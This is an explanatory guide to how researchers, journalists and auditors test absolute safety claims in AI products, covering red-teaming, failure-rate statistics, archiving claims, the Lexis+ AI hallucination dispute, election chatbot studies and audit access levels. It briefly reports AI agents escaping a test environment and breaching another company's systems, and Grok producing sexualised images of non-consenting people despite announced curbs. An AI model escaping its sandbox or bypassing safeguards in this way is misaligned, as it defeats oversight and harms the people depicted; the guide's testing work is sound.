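# How outsiders can check absolute safety claims in published AI policies

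## What an absolute safety claim is

An absolute safety claim is a published statement that a protection in an AI product has no exceptions. For example, a company may say that nobody can bypass its filter, that its software redacts every name, or that its service erases everything users delete. Words such as "never", "all", "zero" and "cannot" are signs of such a claim. Companies make these claims to customers, parents and regulators, few of whom can check them as they read. Researchers, journalists, campaign groups, auditors and officials do sometimes check them, often without the company's help, using methods from statistics, computer security and consumer research.

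The company that publishes a claim may not have built the model behind its product. A developer trains an AI model or substantially extends what one can do. A deployer offers or uses an AI system in its own product or service, whether or not it built the underlying model. A bank whose help-desk chatbot runs on another firm's model is a deployer. OpenAI is both, because it trains the models behind ChatGPT and also runs ChatGPT. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, separates internal deployment, inside an organisation, from external deployment to customers or the public. The EU's AI Act defines the roles a little differently. Its definitions, which appear in the European Commission's *Article 3*, call a firm a "provider" if it develops a system, or has one developed, and markets it under its own name. A "deployer" is anyone who uses a system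 under their own authority for more than personal purposes. A company that sells a chatbot under its own brand can therefore be a provider under the Act and a deployer in the broader sense.

A deployer can make promises about a model it does not control. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose deep inspections of the most advanced developers but not of pure deployers, because developers control the systems' basic behavior. They add that an audit of a downstream company would be fully credible only if the underlying model had also been audited. Few companies that only build on a model are likely to be inspected this way soon, so outside tests are the main check on what they publish.

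Companies make safety claims wherever they describe their products, including in usage policies, help pages, launch announcements, sales material and disclosures required by statute. Sales material can matter as much as a formal policy. The AI Act defines a system's "intended purpose" by what the provider specified in promotional or sales material, as well as in the instructions for use and the technical documentation.

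### Four kinds of claim

An impossibility claim is a claim that no input or user can produce a given result. IntelliVision, a Californian maker of facial recognition software, told customers that a photo or video image could not fool its system. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that the company lacked adequate support for this claim, and the company settled. A random sample of ordinary faces would be a poor test of such a system, because an impostor doesn't behave like a random visitor and needs only one trick that works, even if it is one in a million.

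The suitable method is an adversarial test, or red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a safeguard fail. Spelda and Stritecky (2025), in *Security practices in AI development*, point out that other language models can do the attacking as well as people, and that the term doesn't refer to a well-defined procedure. Two red teams may have done very different amounts of work, so a tester has to state a threat model, meaning who is trying to defeat the safeguard and with what skill, access and time. Threat models can range from someone holding a printed photograph up to a camera to someone spending a week in a studio making a convincing video.

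A zero-error claim says that a system makes no mistakes of a given kind. Examples include IntelliVision's "zero gender or racial bias" and the "hallucination-free" citations that vendors of legal research tools have advertised. Testing such a claim doesn't require an attacker, because any mistakes should turn up in ordinary use. The tester defines a set of uses, draws cases from it, runs them and counts the failures. The result is a failure rate, the share of cases in which the claimed protection does not hold. Most such work is black-box testing, which uses only a system's inputs and outputs, not its code, model or logs. *Auditing Algorithms*, an overview of the method, uses the term "algorithm audit" for repeatedly querying a system and observing its output to draw conclusions about its workings and effects.

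With a feature claim, a company asserts that a named protection exists and works as described. In January 2026, after a public outcry over sexualised pictures of women and children, the safety team at Elon Musk's social media platform X announced restrictions on its chatbot Grok. As DW reported, the team had put in place "technological measures to prevent the Grok account from allowing" users to edit real people into bikinis and similar clothing, and the restriction covered paying subscribers too. (The verb "prevent" pulls this towards an impossibility claim. Real sentences often straddle the categories, and the tester then has to choose which reading to test.)

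To test a feature, someone has to get into the situation it is supposed to handle and see what happens, ideally without the company knowing. In a mystery-shopper study, testers do this by posing as ordinary users so that the company does not treat them differently. MRS's *Mystery Shopping Research Guidelines* (2013), from the British market research society, describes trained people who act as potential customers and report back in a detailed and objective way. Britain's financial regulator uses mystery shopping because it is very hard to establish after the event what a firm said to a genuine customer, as the FCA's *SUP 2.4 'Mystery shopping'* explains. It is also hard to establish afterward what a chatbot said to a genuine user, and safety features for teenagers, such as alerts to parents, should be tested in the same way.

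Process claims concern what a company does internally, which users cannot see. OpenAI tells ChatGPT users that it permanently removes deleted chats from its systems within 30 days, but for part of 2025 it did not do so for most consumer accounts. OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) explains that a court order in the newspaper's lawsuit required the company to keep those chats until 26 September 2025. A user who deleted a chat that summer would have seen it disappear from their account immediately, as usual, while OpenAI kept a copy under legal hold. The user could not have discovered the copy by querying ChatGPT.

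Whether the retention broke the promise depends on which page the user had read. OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* includes the exception for legal obligations in the same sentence as the 30-day limit. OpenAI's *How is data retained in the macOS app* first states without qualification that deleted chats "are fully removed" within 30 days, then gives the exceptions separately.

Checking a process claim takes records, staff interviews or a legal power to demand documents. This is auditing in the accountant's sense. Brundage and colleagues define an audit as a systematic, evidence-based process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to give assurance that stated information is accurate or that the organisation meets a standard. In this field, "audit" can also mean querying a system, and headlines saying that researchers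 "audited" a chatbot usually use the word in that sense.

### One failure against any number of passes

A claim that something never happens covers every case, including those nobody has tried. One confirmed counterexample refutes it. A counterexample is confirmed if the failure is real, repeatable, and covered by the wording of the claim. Many apparent refutations do not meet the last condition.

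Passed tests can put an upper bound on a system's failure rate, but no finite number of them can bring that bound to zero. Suppose that a system fails at some rate p on a defined set of uses, and that a tester draws n cases from that set independently. The chance that all n pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance at 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, the highest failure rate still consistent with a clean result at 95% confidence. After 299 cases with no failures, the bound is 1%. After 3,000, it is 0.1%, which would mean a thousand failures a day for a service that handles a million requests daily.

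A tester can't solve this by trying everything, either. Spelda and Stritecky borrow an argument from software engineering, where even simple logic makes the number of possible paths through a program grow exponentially. Thirty yes-or-no branches allow more than a billion paths. Engineers test a fraction of them and infer the rest, relying on assumptions about how errors are spread across the untested paths. The problem is worse for a language model because it accepts any text.

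Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, describes an asymmetry in how far a failure and a clean result should shift a reader's belief about whether a system can produce a given harmful output under any method of asking. If the testing procedure raises a false alarm one time in a hundred, a reproduced failure multiplies the odds that the system can produce the output by a hundred. A clean result barely changes those odds when the failure is rare, however many prompts were tested, because a system that seldom fails would most likely have passed too.

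Kaur argues that passing a test has value. A clean result can be strong evidence about how often failures happen, and its strength depends on the quality of the search as well as its size. Kaur imagines a team of attackers who break 90% of weak systems and only 10% of sound ones. One failed campaign by that team is about as much evidence that a system is sound as 4,400 clean prompts from a fixed list, if a weak system would fail on one prompt in a thousand and a sound one on one in two thousand. The numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured such a team. Even so, a company's report that its system survived a skilled attack is useful, provided that the company does not claim the system "cannot be bypassed".

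### What a refutation leaves open

Disproving "never fails" shows that a company published a false statement, but not that the product is dangerous. Kaur's arithmetic illustrates the difference. Suppose a tester wants to know whether a system fails on 1% of prompts or on 0.5%, runs 520 prompts, and sees exactly one failure. That failure disproves any claim of zero failures. But a system with a 1% failure rate would fail about five times on average, so the result favours the 0.5% rate by nearly seven to one.

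The severity of a failure also matters. A tool that promises complete redaction breaks that promise whether it misses one first name or one patient's diagnosis, but missing the diagnosis is worse.

Refuting an impossibility claim, in particular, may add little to what specialists already assumed. The US Government Accountability Office's *Malicious Use Of Generative AI* (2025) reports that the standards agency NIST and others have found that nobody can fully secure any AI system. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), sophisticated attackers given ten attempts got past safeguards about half the time. The fact that someone beat a filter is therefore a weak reason to avoid the product, and it is more useful to know how much effort it took.

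Refuting an absolute claim also doesn't show how a company's system compares with others. A filter advertised as impossible to bypass that fails once in ten thousand attempts is better than a rival's filter that fails once in a hundred, even if the rival made no claim that could be refuted. Testing only what companies claim would reward the ones that claim least. Brundage and colleagues recognize this problem and want auditors to measure companies against outside standards too, since verifying a statement such as "we thought about safety before deploying this system" achieves little.

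Journalists who tested Grok after X's announcement also tested its rivals, which any comparison between them requires. In the test behind Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026), nine reporters uploaded clothed photographs of themselves and one another and asked for sexualised versions, often adding that the person had not consented. The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* reports that Grok complied with 45 of 55 prompts in mid-January and with 29 of 43 in a second round later that month. The reporters then put the same or nearly the same prompts to ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama, and all three declined every time.

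This result has two limits. The reporters wrote the prompts to probe for failure, so 45 out of 55 is not the rate at which Grok produces such pictures in general use. X's statement also covered only "the Grok account", meaning the chatbot's public presence on the platform, where Reuters found that far fewer such images were appearing. The failures came from the Grok chatbot, so they refute the impression that X had solved the problem but do not strictly contradict the sentence its safety team published.

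### Who tests, and what they can see

Academics, journalists and campaign groups mostly see what any customer sees. They can open accounts, type prompts and record answers. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, place outside researchers, civil society and ordinary users at the black-box level, and say these groups notice behaviour that never appears in a company's controlled tests. Outsiders can also choose their own questions and publish without permission. They mostly can't check process claims unless a lawsuit or a leak makes the records public.

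Hired or invited auditors usually get more access than journalists do, but they can be less free to investigate because the company helps set the terms. They may see internal documents, evaluation protocols and some signals from inside the model, an arrangement known as grey-box access. Brundage and colleagues note that the contracts are rarely public and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) describe an example in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* After autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three researchers carried out the only external investigation, over six days at OpenAI's offices. They had seven questions, all agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact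 any non-public information from their report.

Regulators can check the most. Vadlamani and colleagues put their access between grey-box and white-box (full visibility into the model and its training), and list system logs among the things they may review. Regulators can also test from the outside, as the FCA does when it sends in shoppers with recording equipment. Unlike other outsiders, they can also allege that a company lacks adequate evidence for a claim, without having to prove the claim false. In the IntelliVision case, the FTC could allege this about the company's claim that nobody could fool its face scanner with a photograph, without having to fool the scanner itself.

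## Recording a claim and turning it into a test

A tester first has to copy the claim down exactly, because companies edit their web pages. In October 2023, LexisNexis, which sells access to case law and other legal material, launched Lexis+ AI, a research chatbot that answers lawyers' questions and cites cases. Such tools are prone to "hallucination", meaning they make up false information. In its launch press release, LexisNexis promised "hallucination-free linked legal citations". The next spring, Serena Wellen, a vice president at the company, wrote in *How Lexis+ AI Delivers Hallucination-Free Linked Legal Citations* that the citations were "100% hallucination-free".

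The same web address now leads to a different text. *How Lexis+ AI Delivers Trustworthy Linked Legal Citations* (Wellen, 2024) now offers "validated legal citations" and calls them "verified and reliable". The page still carries the date 3 May 2024, so anyone who cites it by that date will attribute the later wording to May 2024.

A company can also change the wording of its earlier statements when it quotes them. The headline of LexisNexis's press release launching Lexis+ AI described its linked legal citations as "hallucination-free". The British version of Wellen's post, *How Lexis+ AI Delivers Linked Legal Citations*, omits that adjective and quotes the announcement as "with linked legal citations". LexisNexis's *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses* (2024) quotes it as "authority-backed linked legal citations". A tester should therefore copy a claim from the document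 that first made it.

### Capturing the page

A usable record contains the exact sentence and the paragraphs around it, the page's title and address, the date the tester saw it, the country the page is for, and the product's name and version.

The version matters because a test result may not carry over to the next release. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford-led study of legal research tools, last tested Lexis+ AI on 22 April 2024. LexisNexis released a second-generation product later that month, and the researchers state that their results do not cover it. Their test therefore bears on the launch claim of October 2023, but may not bear on Wellen's post, which could describe the newer product.

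Products often show no version number. Magesh and colleagues noticed Lexis+ AI's answers changing during their study and could not tell whether LexisNexis or the supplier of the underlying model was responsible. Without a version number, the best a tester can do is record the date of every query.

A screenshot is weak evidence to a sceptic because the tester could have altered it, so a copy held by a third party is better. Internet Archive's *Save Pages in the Wayback Machine* describes the simplest way to make one. The tester pastes the page's address into the Save Page Now form, and the archive stores the page and returns a permanent link. The form saves one page at a time, so the tester has to save the terms of service and each help page separately. It doesn't work on sites that prohibit crawling (automated copying). Aarhus University's *Internet Archive Save Page Now* warns that the archive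 also applies these prohibitions retroactively, so a saved page can later become unavailable, and recommends keeping local copies as well. Embedded video and interactive features often fail to save, according to Boston College Law Library's *Web Archive*, so a claim in a product demonstration needs a screen recording.

Press reports of a claim need saving too. Some news publishers now block the Wayback Machine because they fear AI companies will use it to collect their articles, according to the Internet Archive's *FAQ*.

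The archive has to be trustworthy. In February 2026, editors of the English Wikipedia agreed to stop using archive.today, which the encyclopedia had linked to almost 700,000 times. *English Wikipedia deprecates archive.today after DDoS against blog, altered content* (Mitchsavl, 2026) reports that the site had attacked a small blog and that its operator had altered some stored pages, replacing one of the operator's own aliases with the blog owner's name. A tester who keeps copies in two unrelated archives and on their own disk can compare them to detect a change to any one.

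Somebody may have already saved the largest AI companies' pages. Open Terms Archive's *GenAI EU* has tracked 56 sets of terms from 12 generative AI services since November 2025, checking them twice a day. The Midas Project, the watchdog group that published *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, runs a dashboard that tracks changes to safety policies. Neither is likely to have a small deployer's sales page. An investigator who expects to go to court can also consult the United Nations' *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations*, which covers how to gather and preserve online evidence, although it concerns human rights violations and international crimes, not advertising.

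### How legal technology companies changed their wording

Outsiders can use archived pages to compare a whole industry's past and present promises. *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* does this for companies that sell AI tools to lawyers. LLRX, a legal research site, lists the article on the author page of Damien Charlotin, an arbitration lawyer and data scientist who maintains a database of AI hallucinations. The article had been published by 4 June 2026, when Pacifici's post of the same title (2026) linked to it.

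Charlotin expected that vendors had promised hallucination-free products and then backed away. Most had overclaimed and later retreated, but the main vendors had been a bit more cautious than expected.

LexisNexis dropped its absolute wording on its American page, but the Australian version of Wellen's post kept the original title and opening paragraph. UnlikelyAI, a startup, put "hallucination-free" at the top of its landing page in mid-2025 and later removed it, though Charlotin thinks the company still implies it. CourtAid, a small vendor, claimed in December 2023 to be "eliminating the potential for misinformation and hallucination", which is an impossibility claim. The company does not seem to have repeated this in later marketing, but the old post was still online.

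Other companies softened their claims. Casetext wrote that its CoCounsel assistant "does not make up facts". After Thomson Reuters, which owns the case-law database Westlaw, bought Casetext in August 2023, it marketed CoCounsel in terms of reducing or minimising hallucinations and told users to verify everything. vLex advertised safeguards "to ensure only real cases and materials are referenced" until mid-2024, then switched to the slogan "trust but verify".

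Charlotin found little evidence that Harvey, one of the earliest companies in the field, had ever promised outputs free of hallucination. Harvey had published its hallucination rate instead. Charlotin also credits Legora with restraint, but on much weaker evidence, because the Wayback Machine holds only a few hard-to-use snapshots of its site. A company with few archived pages may have made promises that nobody saved.

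The review covers only written online marketing, and Charlotin suspects that sales and training staff have been more optimistic in person. One lawyer, explaining an error-filled filing, said the vendor Eve had given presentations to the firm and "assured me in training sessions there were safeguards in place". Web archives don't capture training sessions, so a tester who wants spoken claims needs slides, recordings or witnesses.

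Charlotin also chose which vendors to review, and invites readers to suggest others, so the review can't show what share of the industry overclaimed. Charlotin thinks these tools are much better now than in 2024, even though their makers promise less, so weaker wording doesn't mean that a product got worse.

### Collecting the qualifiers

Next the tester gathers every statement that limits the claim, from the same page, the help pages, the terms of service and notices inside the product. LexisNexis published several such statements. The headline of its launch release promises hallucination-free citations, but the text says only that the product "minimizes the risk of invented content". In the original post, Wellen concedes that no generative AI tool can deliver 100% accuracy, adds that "our promise is not perfection, but that all linked legal citations are hallucination-free", and tells users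 to review any citation without a link.

Jeff Pfeifer, LexisNexis's chief product officer, explained the citation links in a statement published in Artificial Lawyer's *Stanford GenAI Study Debacle* (2024). A link lets the user open and review the source. A missing link means that the company could not validate the citation against its own data.

With these qualifiers, the claim covers only linked citations, not whole answers. Qualifiers also need dates, because a company can add one after a test. Charlotin noticed that in mid-2025 LexisNexis added a disclaimer to its older posts saying that "externally authored materials" did not necessarily reflect its views. The disclaimer appeared even on the post by Wellen, its own vice president.

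### Two readings of "hallucination-free"

Even with the qualifiers, LexisNexis's promise could plausibly mean only that every linked case exists or, more broadly, that the answers are true.

To test the narrow reading, the tester opens each link and checks that it leads to a real case with the name, court and date given in the answer. This is slow but requires no legal training. The claim is also nearly true by design. If the software adds a link only after finding the case in LexisNexis's database, a nonexistent case would be linked only if the matching failed.

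Testing the broad reading requires a lawyer to read the answer and the cited cases and check whether a later court has overruled them. Magesh and colleagues tested something close to this reading. They counted a response as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or wrongly asserted that a source supported a statement.

One example from Magesh and colleagues would pass the first test and fail the second. They asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional. It offered a case called *Luther v. Locke*, with a citation to a real decision by a different judge. Magesh and colleagues say this citation is "hallucination-free" only in a narrow sense. They point out that, by the same standard, a tool would have a perfect record if it answered every question with a link to *Brown v. Board of Education*, the school desegregation case.

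The company's qualifiers favour the narrow reading. LexisNexis (2025) later came close to stating it outright, describing the citations as "real, verifiable, and linked to primary legal sources". Many readers took the promise more broadly, though. LawNext's *LexisNexis Rolls Out Lexis+ AI for General Availability* (2023) quoted the promise about citations correctly in its text, but its headline had the company promising hallucination-free answers. Charlotin found a US case in which a party quoted Wellen's opening paragraph and described relying on an "explicit assurance of citation accuracy". The attorney ended up with a $3,500 fine. The word itself doesn't settle the matter, because vendors use it inconsistently. Magesh and colleagues found one Thomson Reuters executive apparently using "hallucination" only for invented cases, statutes and regulations, and another using it for any plausible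 but completely false response. (How the law decides what a reasonable reader would understand is a separate question, which belongs with enforcement.)

An auditor should report both the broad and the narrow result. If only the broad result appears, the company can answer that it never promised accurate answers. LexisNexis responded in much this way in June 2024, after the Stanford researchers reported that Lexis+ AI had given false or misleading information on more than one in six of their questions. The company repeated that its promise was "not perfection" and that all linked citations were hallucination-free. If only the narrow result appears, lawyers may think that a working link means a correct answer.

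A tester can count both bad links and faulty answers from a single set of answers. The first count is out of all linked citations and the second is out of all answers, so they shouldn't be merged into one rate.

### A template with six blanks

Before running a test, the tester writes down what would count as a failure and under what conditions. Six items cover most of what a reader will later want to know. The table lists them for an impossibility claim like IntelliVision's about its face scanner, and for LexisNexis's claim on the narrow reading. The face-scanner test is invented. The LexisNexis test uses the product and dates from Magesh and colleagues, but not their definition of failure.

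| Blank | "A photo or video cannot fool the scanner" | "All linked legal citations are hallucination-free" |
|---|---|---|
| Which system and version? | One named software release, with one named camera | Lexis+ AI for US customers, before the second-generation release |
| Which users? | An impostor, and an enrolled person who agrees to the test | Lawyers with an ordinary subscription |
| Which uses? | Identity checks at an office door, in indoor light | Questions about US law, each in a new conversation |
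| What counts as failure? | The scanner accepts a picture as the live person, and does so again on a repeat | A link opens no case, or a different case from the one in the answer |
| Over what period? | Two weeks, ending early if the software changes | 22 March to 22 April 2024 |
| Against how determined an opponent? | One untrained person with a printer, a phone and two days | None; testers ask ordinary questions |

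Switching the second test to the broad reading changes only the fourth blank, to "the answer contains a false statement, or cites a source that does not support it". The test would cost much more, though, because a lawyer would have to read everything.

The last blank needs thought even when nobody is attacking the system. Of the 202 questions that Magesh and colleagues asked, 22 rested on a false premise. One asked for a case establishing that a pedestrian can steal sunlight from solar panels. A confused client might ask such a question sincerely, but a vendor could call it a trap. The researchers reported these questions separately, so a reader who objects to them can exclude them.

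People who did not write the definition of failure should also be able to apply it consistently. Magesh and colleagues gave 48 responses to a fourth scorer who had seen only the written criteria and had not talked to the first three. The fourth scorer reached the same verdict 85% of the time. If two people with the same instructions often disagree about what failed, the tester should rewrite the definition before starting the test.

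### Mistakes in choosing the target

A tester can easily end up testing a claim the company never made. Someone who worked from LawNext's headline, for example, would be checking a promise about answers, and LexisNexis had not made that promise in those words. The Stanford study had a related problem. Thomson Reuters had written that it avoids hallucinations "by relying on the trusted content within Westlaw", but the first version of the study tested a different Thomson Reuters product, Ask Practical Law AI, which searches practice guides written by in-house lawyers.

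Thomson Reuters objected that researching case law was not the product's intended use, and LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) called the resulting comparison with LexisNexis "by no means a fair comparison". The researchers replied that the company had refused their requests for the Westlaw tool. Thomson Reuters then granted access, and the Westlaw tool hallucinated more often than the one it had complained about. The objection was still sound when the company made it, because until then the study contained no test of the claim about Westlaw. A tester who can't get the right product should report that claim as untested. (Thomson Reuters had also advertised Ask Practical Law AI as an alternative to AI that "just makes things up", so the researchers did have a claim to test there, but a different one.)

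Ignoring a published exception can invalidate a result that looks decisive. In a footnote, Magesh and colleagues mention a 2024 report of Lexis+ AI citing cases decided in 2025. The promise covers only linked citations, so the tester has to find out whether these citations had links before counting them as evidence against even the narrow reading.

### Fixing the definition in advance

The most tempting mistake is to choose the definition of failure after seeing the results. Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers, including refusals, to more than 60% of the Stanford questions, and hallucinated on fewer than one in five. Counting only hallucinations as failures gives a failure rate below 20%, while counting incomplete answers as well raises it to about 80%. Either definition may be defensible, but a tester who chooses afterwards can pick the one that gives the rate they want.

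Companies can do this too. In its reply to the study, LexisNexis correctly announced that its product gave accurate answers at "more than three times" the rate of Ask Practical Law AI. But LawNext described the two products as "more or less equal" in the number of hallucinated answers, a measure closer to what LexisNexis had been advertising.

Preregistration helps readers check whether a tester changed the questions or scoring rules after testing began. The tester files both with a public registry, which stamps them with the date, before testing starts. Anyone can later compare this plan with the published report. Magesh and colleagues registered their study and its questions on 22 March 2024 and started running the questions the same day.

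The testers also disclosed their departures from the plan. They had tried one question on a tool before registering that question, and they slightly reworded some others during the test to draw out factual answers. Excluding the reworded questions made little difference to the hallucination rates. Two of the striking errors they use as illustrations came from earlier trial runs, and they left both out of the results. Readers can judge whether such departures matter only when testers publish their plan.

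Preregistration doesn't show whether the tester ran the questions privately beforehand, and it doesn't fix a poor definition of failure. If a claim has two readings, the plan should define failure for both. A public plan also gives the company a chance to read the questions before the test, so some registries offer an embargo, which records the date the tester files the plan but keeps the text private until later.

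## Choosing a level of access and testing lawfully

After filing the plan, the tester has to decide how much of the system to look at. An ordinary account is enough to test a promise about a chatbot's answers, but not a process claim such as a promise to delete data. The table lists the main levels of access, from least to most. An application programming interface (API) lets other companies' software send prompts to a model.

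| Level of access | What a tester can learn | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Public documents | What the company discloses, and whether its pages contradict one another | Whether the product behaves as described |
| Ordinary user account | What a customer on that plan, in that country, receives | Why a failure happened, and anything internal |
| Developer interface | How a named model answers many prompts under fixed settings | Filters, banners and search tools that exist only in the consumer product |
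| Negotiated research access | Often unreleased versions, higher usage limits or some logs | Whatever the contract leaves out |
| Access by statute | Data a platform would rather keep, for approved projects | Services and topics outside the law |
| Audit with internal records | Whether staff followed the process the company describes | Careful deception, except in the deepest audits |

A higher level of access doesn't always include everything available at lower levels. Brundage and colleagues warn of "configuration drift", in which auditors examine one set-up of a system while the public uses another, with different filters or hidden instructions. An auditor with extensive internal records should still test the system through an ordinary account.

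### Scoring what companies publish

Between July 2023 and July 2024, sixteen AI companies signed eight voluntary commitments with the White House. The broad commitments covered areas such as red-teaming, information sharing and the security of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues turned the commitments into a scorecard.

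The researchers split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, two to seven per commitment, using the commitments' own wording. The seventh commitment, for example, has four indicators, covering whether the company empowers its trust and safety teams, advances safety research, advances privacy and protects children. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 company-indicator pairs, giving a source and a quotation for each score. They agreed on 75.6% of the pairs, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

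OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%, and Apple lowest, at 13.3%. The average was a little over 50%. On the security of model weights, eleven companies scored zero and none scored above 66.7%. The abstract gives the average for that commitment as 17%, while the results section gives 22.9%. The higher figure can't be right, because with those scores the average could not exceed 21%.

A zero means that the researchers found no adequate document, not that the company did nothing. They counted only what companies had published about themselves by the end of 2024, and excluded leaks and press reports. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. A company could therefore score full marks for a detailed blog post, or zero despite excellent security if it had published nothing about it.

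Companies could also earn points without doing much. The commitment to mark AI-generated sound and images had the highest average score, 92.2%, partly because companies that make no such models met it automatically. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although Wang and colleagues note that encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation. The scores therefore reflect disclosure more than behaviour.

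The *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) uses a wider range of evidence, adding safety benchmark results, news reports and a survey of the companies. It is published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, and covers nine companies and 37 indicators. This edition is the first to track major safety incidents and military use. Seven experts graded the companies, each deciding how much weight to give the indicators. Anthropic got the highest overall grade, a C+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

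The Index includes evidence of behaviour, in the form of benchmarks and incidents, as well as paperwork. But ten of its indicators concern information sharing, including whether the company answered the institute's own survey, which five of the nine did. The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify individual company claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. Someone checking an absolute claim can use either project to find documents quickly, but will still have to test the product. Neither project covers the many small deployers that build on other firms' models.

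### The consumer product and the developer interface

A consumer chatbot is a model plus whatever the company adds to it, such as hidden instructions, filters, web search and notices on the page. The developer interface usually gives access to the model with fewer of these additions. Testers like it because a script can send thousands of prompts under the same settings, but the results may not apply to the product most people use.

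In early 2024, the investigative newsroom Proof News and academic partners asked experts, including election officials, to rate more than 130 answers that five models gave to voting questions through developer interfaces. A Meta spokesman called the findings "meaningless" because they did not mirror what a person would typically experience with a chatbot, according to PBS News' *Chatbot info on U.S. elections is inaccurate, misleading*.

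The reporters then asked four consumer chatbots six of their questions. Proof News' *Leading AI Companies OpenAI and Anthropic Are Not Keeping Their Election Promises* reports that Meta AI and Google's Gemini sent voters elsewhere for information, as their makers had promised. The free versions of ChatGPT and Claude never linked to the voting-information sites that OpenAI and Anthropic had named. The companies' objection was therefore valid for Meta and Google, but not for OpenAI and Anthropic.

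Individual answers also differed. Asked whether a voter could wear a MAGA hat to the polls in Texas, GPT-4 answered yes through the developer interface. ChatGPT correctly answered that Texas bans clothing promoting a candidate within 100 feet of a polling place. But the free ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5, an older and weaker model, so the second test changed the model as well as the interface. The comparison can't show whether ChatGPT's better answer was due to the wrapping, an update or chance.

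A more convincing comparison would put the same questions to the same model through both channels on the same days, and publish a failure rate for each. Graders also have to look at the whole screen. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) describes a banner that directs Claude's users to TurboVote, a nonpartisan voting-information service, when they ask about elections. The banner sits outside the generated answer, so someone who collects only the answer's text will miss it.

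Other election researchers have tested only consumer products. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) tested the default consumer models of six developers with 15 ordinary voter questions, and with five adversarial prompts per state. States United's main study collected 402 responses from ChatGPT and the AI summaries in Google's search results.

Testers of consumer products have less control over what they are testing. Around 2 February 2026, partway through States United's study, Google began answering election queries with bare lists of links instead of written summaries. The share of responses that mentioned an official state election site fell from 55.6% to zero. States United had also planned to test whether an account with a history of election-sceptic browsing got different answers. All 79 responses from that account were lists of links, so the researchers could not separate the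 effect of the account from that of the new format.

They also asked Google's AI why the format had changed, and its reply mentioned making AI search more monetizable. States United treats this as the platform's stated rationale. Unless somebody at Google confirms it, it is weak evidence, because a chatbot's explanation of its maker's motives is just generated text.

The right version to test is the one the claim describes. A tester checking a bank's promise about its help-desk chatbot needs to use that chatbot, because the underlying model lacks the bank's instructions and filters. The developer interface is the right choice when the company makes its promise to developers. It is also useful for finding likely failures cheaply, provided the tester then reproduces them in the consumer product.

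### Access by agreement and by statute

Some companies let selected researchers see more than customers can, but the company decides who gets in and when. Thomson Reuters, for example, gave the Stanford team access to its Westlaw tool only after the team had published results for a different product. In 2024, AI as Normal Technology's *A safe harbor for AI evaluation and red teaming* described researchers having to wait for approval from unresponsive access programmes or risk losing their accounts. Researchers who get access should publish the terms of the agreement, especially any right the company has to see or delay the findings.

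In the European Union, Article 40 of the Digital Services Act gives some researchers a legal route to platform data. It applies to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU that the European Commission has designated as very large. Researchers who want non-public data apply to the national regulator where the company is established, which for many US firms is Ireland's. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, keep the data secure and publish their results free of charge. Their project must concern systemic risks in the EU or the platform's measures against them. The detailed rules for these requests took effect on 29 October 2025.

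The same article requires platforms to let qualifying researchers, including some at nonprofits, collect data that is already public. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, in part for obstructing this access. X's terms had barred eligible researchers from scraping (automatically copying) its public data.

Article 40 is of limited use for checking AI claims. It may cover a chatbot built into a designated platform, but not a redaction tool sold to hospitals. A company that receives a data request can ask the regulator to change it if complying would expose trade secrets or create a serious security risk. Researchers studying systemic risk also have no general right to data for checking a single claim on a sales page.

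### Audits with internal records

Brundage and colleagues argue that outsiders who see only public information can't verify many important claims. Companies rarely publish the exact conditions of their safety tests, and outsiders can't tell whether a company softened or withheld bad results. Some systems are never released outside the company. Companies also have good reasons to keep some details secret, such as exactly which attacks they are defending against.

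Outsiders most need the company's records when checking process claims, because no prompt will reveal whether managers followed the release checklist. They need them less for zero-error claims, because a customer can tell that a citation is invented without seeing the records.

One proposal for auditing the most advanced developers defines four "AI Assurance Levels", which indicate how far to trust an audit's findings. The costs below are rough estimates.

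| Level | Time and access | What auditors could catch | What they could miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; developer interface, some internal documents | Basic failures of safeguards; glaring gaps between policy and documents | Intentional concealment; practice that differs from the documents | $300,000–$600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Months; deeper system access, test logs, staff interviews | Negligence; cherry-picked test results | Problems in systems they did not sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
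| 3, high | Several years; full access to models, staff and decisions | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, short-notice inspections | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Methods of evasion that nobody yet knows | Several million dollars a year |

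In January 2026 they considered only the first level achievable immediately and expected the second to become feasible by the middle of the year. They judged the third very difficult and the fourth infeasible, and they write that even the fourth would offer no absolute guarantee. Their sample conclusion for a first-level audit is that three weeks of testing found no evidence that a system could reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. A company that turned this into "cannot assist with cyberattacks" would be claiming far more than the auditors had.

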